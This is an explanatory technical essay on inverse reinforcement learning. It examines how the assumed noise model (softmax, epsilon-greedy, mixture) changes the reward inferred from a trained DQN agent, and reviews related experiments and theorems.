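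### Plotting departures against the action gap

A simple check can show which kinds of mistake an agent makes:

1. Freeze the network and record the agent's choices over many visits to many states.
2. Compute the action gap of every action in those states. This needs Q*, so it works best in an environment small enough to solve exactly, like Catch.
3. Group the actions by their gaps, and plot how often the agent takes an action in each group when it is available.

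For junctions like the robot's, the models predict the following rates.

| Model | Gap 0.1 | Gap 1 | Gap 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 5.7 | 36% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, correct values | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, value errors of 0.2 | 35% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Mixture, β = 5.7 and λ = 0.1 | 35% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The softmax curve keeps falling towards zero, while the curve for an epsilon-greedy agent with correct values is flat. Value errors raise the left end of that flat line, which gives almost the same curve as the mixture. The near-optimality model limits only the total loss, which is the sum of each action's rate multiplied by its gap, so it predicts no particular shape.

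The gaps must come from Q* or a good substitute. If the observer uses the network's own Q-values, the greedy action has a gap of zero by definition, and every epsilon-greedy agent produces a flat line. That plot still tests whether the exploration rule works as the code describes, but it doesn't show the value errors. The right-hand end of the plot needs a lot of data when ε is small. With ε at 0.001 and 18 actions, an agent takes a given non-greedy action about once in 18,000 visits, so it is more practical to read the rate from the code.

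Either the mixture or an epsilon-greedy agent with value errors could produce the plot, so the observer also has to look at individual states. Suppose the agent visits each of many such junctions 40 times. Under the mixture, it would step east about 14 times at every junction. With fixed value errors, it would step east about 37 times at some junctions and about once at the others.

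## Whether the wrong noise model changes the goal inferred

A plot of departures against action gaps may show that the softmax is the wrong model for a robot, but it can't show whether the goal inferred with that model will be wrong. In most published experiments, a planner that used the inferred reward still acted well. Fewer experiments compared the inferred reward with the true one, and in those the match was less close. No published study appears to have compared a softmax, a mixture and a near-optimality model on the record of a trained DQN agent, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

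### How an error in the policy becomes an error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of a demonstrator can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's true policy and the assumed one, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. The KL divergence is the extra loss per step, which was 0.74 nats for the exploring robot's best-fitting softmax.

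In the worst case, a noise model can be arbitrarily accurate and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any assumed model, record and tolerance, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator whose divergence from the model stays within the tolerance in every state and under every reward. The squared distance between the inferred and true rewards still exceeds half its largest possible value, even though the record contains only the demonstrator's most likely actions. The proof needs continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, because it alters the demonstrator's probabilities only at the recorded actions. In a continuous range, those points carry almost no probability, so altering them barely changes the divergence. A DQN agent chooses from a short list of actions, so this construction doesn't apply to it.

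Their second theorem gives a bound on the average error:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E_s[ KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy) ]

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, and the average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. The theorem requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change, under both the true policy and the assumed one. It also requires that a single reward fit the data best when the observer uses the true policy.

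An epsilon-greedy agent meets neither condition. Its action probabilities stay constant until the best action changes, so their logarithms have no curvature, and many rewards fit equally well. The softmax model has little curvature too. If β is 1 and only the pit's value is unknown, the curvature at the true value of −10 is about 0.000007. Even if the formula applied, using this curvature as c and the divergence of 0.77 nats at this β would allow an error of about 460 in the pit's value, while the actual error is about 8.

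At the junction, a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose the observer first fits β to the robot's behaviour with the reward known, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend. The observer then keeps that β and, knowing the values of the other exits, infers the pit's value from a record long enough to show the true frequencies.

| Exploration rate | Fitted β | Divergence (nats) | Inferred value of the pit |
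|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | −4.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.4 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 35 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

As the robot explores less, the softmax gets closer to its policy, but the inferred pit gets further from −10. A robot that rarely errs gets a high β, and at a high β even one fall in 4,000 visits implies that falling is nearly as good as collecting the coin. (Most records of ordinary length would contain no fall at an exploration rate of 0.001. The likelihood would then push the pit's value down without limit.)

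Hong and colleagues' own experiments gave much better results, but they tested other kinds of mistake. In three gridworlds with lava, where 30% of moves went astray, the observer had to infer the reward at the goal. The demonstrators followed a softmax but underestimated the chance of going astray, or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished training. In both settings, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

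They also trained a policy to imitate 10 human players of Lunar Lander and mixed it into the observer's model. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the policy's share of the model grew. This is good evidence that more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards. But none of the simulated demonstrators took uniformly random actions, and the reward in each experiment had only one unknown number, so the observer could not attribute a stray action to the wrong part of the reward.

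### Naming the best actions in a 5 × 5 grid

The controlled test closest to the robot's case comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023). The agent had four actions and had to travel from one corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the opposite one. The observer applied maximum-entropy IRL, the forerunner of the maximum-causal-entropy method, to 200 trajectories at a time.

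Perdikis added three kinds of noise. In the first, the demonstrator took a random action with a fixed probability at each step, as an epsilon-greedy agent does. In the second, which the thesis calls random bias, Perdikis distorted the policy once, before generating any trajectories, so all 200 trajectories shared the same distortion. The probability of each action in each state had a fixed chance of being reset to one quarter, and Perdikis then rescaled the probabilities in each state to sum to 1. In the third, some trajectories contained wrong actions on about half their steps, and the other trajectories were optimal.

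Perdikis repeated the experiment 100 times at each noise level and measured how far the inferred reward deviated from the one inferred from noise-free trajectories. Perdikis then ran a planner on the inferred reward to check whether it reached the far corner.

| Noise | Highest level tested | Largest deviation in the reward | Runs out of 100 that missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions at any step | 80% of steps | 120% | 0 below 70% noise, 2 at 70%, 17 at 80% |
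| Same distortion in every trajectory | 40% chance per action | About 35% | Some even at 5% |
| Errors in some trajectories only | 80% of trajectories | Just over 60% | 0 |

When 70% of steps are random, a demonstrator with one best action takes it 47.5% of the time and each of the other three 17.5% of the time. The planner still reached the goal in 98 of 100 runs. This is consistent with the robustness theorem for the softmax, which assumes only that the best action is the most frequent. However, the theorem doesn't cover maximum-entropy methods.

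The biased demonstrators changed the reward less but did more harm to behaviour. Independent random steps average out over 200 trajectories, but a shared distortion remains however many trajectories the observer collects. If the original policy always took one best action in some state, the distortion could make a wrong action equally frequent there, and the observer could then never tell from the data which of the two was best. Fixed errors like these, or those in a DQN agent's learned Q-values, are a bigger threat than a moderate exploration rate to an observer who only wants to name the best actions.

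Perdikis concludes that maximum-entropy IRL tolerates random actions on up to about 70% of steps. That holds for reaching the goal in this grid, but at that noise level the inferred reward was already far from the reference reward, and the deviation grew faster once the noise passed 40% to 50%. The reference reward was also inferred, so the thesis doesn't show how close any of the rewards were to the true reward. The grid had no penalties, so it had nothing like the pit. Perdikis suggests adding negative rewards and obstacles as a next step.

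### Imitating trained game players

Larger experiments have taken demonstrations from trained agents in video games, mostly to show that a method scales. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, used eight trajectories per game from agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These agents were not epsilon-greedy, because PPO learns a probability for each action directly.

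The observer was a version of adversarial IRL, which builds on maximum entropy. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from an imitator's, and the imitator learns to collect the reward the discriminator implies. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the best imitators scored about as well as the demonstrator. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, they learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and scored far below the demonstrator's 400 points. Tucker and colleagues found that the discriminator overfitted the few demonstrations. This overfitting probably mattered more than the noise model.

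They judged the method only by the imitator's score under the true reward. When adversarial IRL works perfectly, it infers a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking it. For the exploring robot, this reward would again make the three wrong exits equally bad, and the imitator would still copy the robot well.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) used DQN agents as demonstrators in *IQ-Learn*. They trained the agents for three small control tasks themselves and used existing ones for the Atari games. The observer learned soft Q-values, treated the demonstrator as a softmax over them, and then computed the reward from them. A penalty on squared rewards kept the estimates finite, which matters when the demonstrator never errs. In the Atari experiments, the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.0001, equivalent to a β of 10,000, so the assumed agent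 was almost greedy.

In describing the demonstrations, Garg and colleagues don't say whether the DQN agents acted greedily or kept an exploration rate. The Pong agents always scored 21, the maximum, so if they explored at all, it didn't lower their scores. With 20 demonstrations per game, the imitators' average scores in six Atari games ranged from 70% of the demonstrator's in BeamRider to 113% in Q*bert. A near-greedy softmax is evidently good enough to imitate a DQN agent. But Garg and colleagues didn't vary the exploration rate, so their results can't show how much random exploration such a model tolerates.

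Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 Atari experiments did not test whether a wrong noise model changes the goal inferred. They trained their demonstrators by reinforcement learning and then had them choose actions by a softmax, so the noise matched the observer's model. The results still show that a method can play well without predicting the demonstrator well. In Pong, both methods played almost perfectly, with IQ-Learn averaging 20.0 points and Bajgar and colleagues' method 19.7. On demonstrations that neither method had seen, the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions was −12.4 for IQ-Learn and −2.1 for the newer method. A uniform guess among Pong's six actions would score −1.8 per action, so if these figures are averages per action, both methods predicted the demonstrator's moves worse than chance.

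This can happen because many moves in Pong make no difference to the score. A planner can choose any of them, but every confident wrong guess lowers the likelihood. Someone who wants only to copy or predict an agent may not need to infer a reward. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes inferring another agent's policy directly from a stream of observations, using deep Q-learning to represent policies.

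### Ranking outcomes

Garg and colleagues also measured how well their inferred rewards correlated with the true ones. For DQN demonstrators, the correlation was 0.99 in CartPole, 0.92 in Lunar Lander and 0.67 in Pong, where the imitator had scored 19 out of 21. For two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.86. Those demonstrators were trained with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, so the observer's model suited them. The tasks differ too much to attribute the low correlation in Pong to the DQN agent's noise.

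A high correlation can also be easy to get. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step that a pole stays balanced, so a correlation can only be measured between episode totals, and any positive, roughly constant reward would score well. At the junction, the reward that an unrestricted softmax observer infers correlates at 0.62 with the true values over the robot's visits. That is close to the Pong figure, yet this reward ranks the corridor and the pit equally.

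The noise model can also change which candidate goal seems to explain an agent best. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how strongly an agent pursues a given goal by fitting the β of a maximum-entropy policy for that goal and measuring how much better the policy predicts the agent than uniform guessing does. In one example, a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, while one that always did so would score 0.69. In a cliff-walking task, the scores of epsilon-greedy policies fell towards 0 as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

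For the exploring robot at the junction, the measure gives 0.29 nats for the true reward and 0.38 nats for the false candidate that makes the corridor the best exit, so the robot seems to pursue the corridor more strongly than the coin. The falling scores in the cliff-walking test still make sense as a trend for one known reward, but comparing scores between rewards is riskier when the agent explores at random.

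The softmax sometimes fits other kinds of trained agent better. *IR³* (2026) infers the reward behind a language model trained on human feedback. The method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original model, and trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward. The optimal policy has exactly this form when training maximises reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model, which is a common set-up for language models. DQN training has no such penalty, so this justification for the softmax doesn't apply to it.

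Sometimes the observer is mainly wrong about what the agent values rather than how it errs. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent in a 5 × 5 grid could go to a reliable reward or to a variable one with a mean of 1. The agent had learned to avoid risk and chose the reliable reward in 9 of 10 episodes. An observer who considers only average rewards would conclude that the variable reward had the lower mean. The paper's method, which models risk aversion and the spread of rewards together, identified both places as rewarding and detected the variance. Modelling the spread without the matching learning method missed the true variance. Adding random steps to the noise model would not have corrected the observer's mistake, because the agent chose the reliable reward deliberately.

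### Predicting the agent in a new environment

Errors that do no harm at the junction can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose the observer knows the values of the other three exits and infers the pit's value from the robot's behaviour at ε = 0.1. The observer then has to predict when the robot will stop pulling a lever that yields either the coin or a fall into the pit. The robot actually stops when the chance of a fall reaches 9%.

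| Assumed β | Inferred value of the pit | Chance of a fall at which the observer expects the robot to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | −4.8 | 17% |
| 1 | −1.8 | 35% |
| 2.84 | −0.08 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.66 | Never |

All four observers correctly name north as the best exit at the junction but are wrong about the lever. An observer with an epsilon-greedy likelihood would make no definite prediction. If the prior allowed any pit value between −20 and 0, the predicted stopping point could be anywhere between 5% and 100%. A near-optimality observer with a tolerance of 0.5 would be about as uncertain, because it would have narrowed the pit's value only to between −17.9 and 1.5.

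A good reward may still fail to predict a DQN agent in a changed environment, because a frozen network doesn't learn new Q-values and acts on the ones it already assigns to the new situation. Garg and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved the starting point in Lunar Lander from the top centre of the screen to the top left. Imitators that had learned only from recorded demonstrations typically flew off the screen. Those that could practise in the changed game learned to fly back to the centre and land, scoring 250 on average.

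They also warn that their inferred rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so we can't simply reuse them in a new environment. This problem would remain even if the noise model were exactly right. It is safer to let the robot learn about the lever and then watch what it does.
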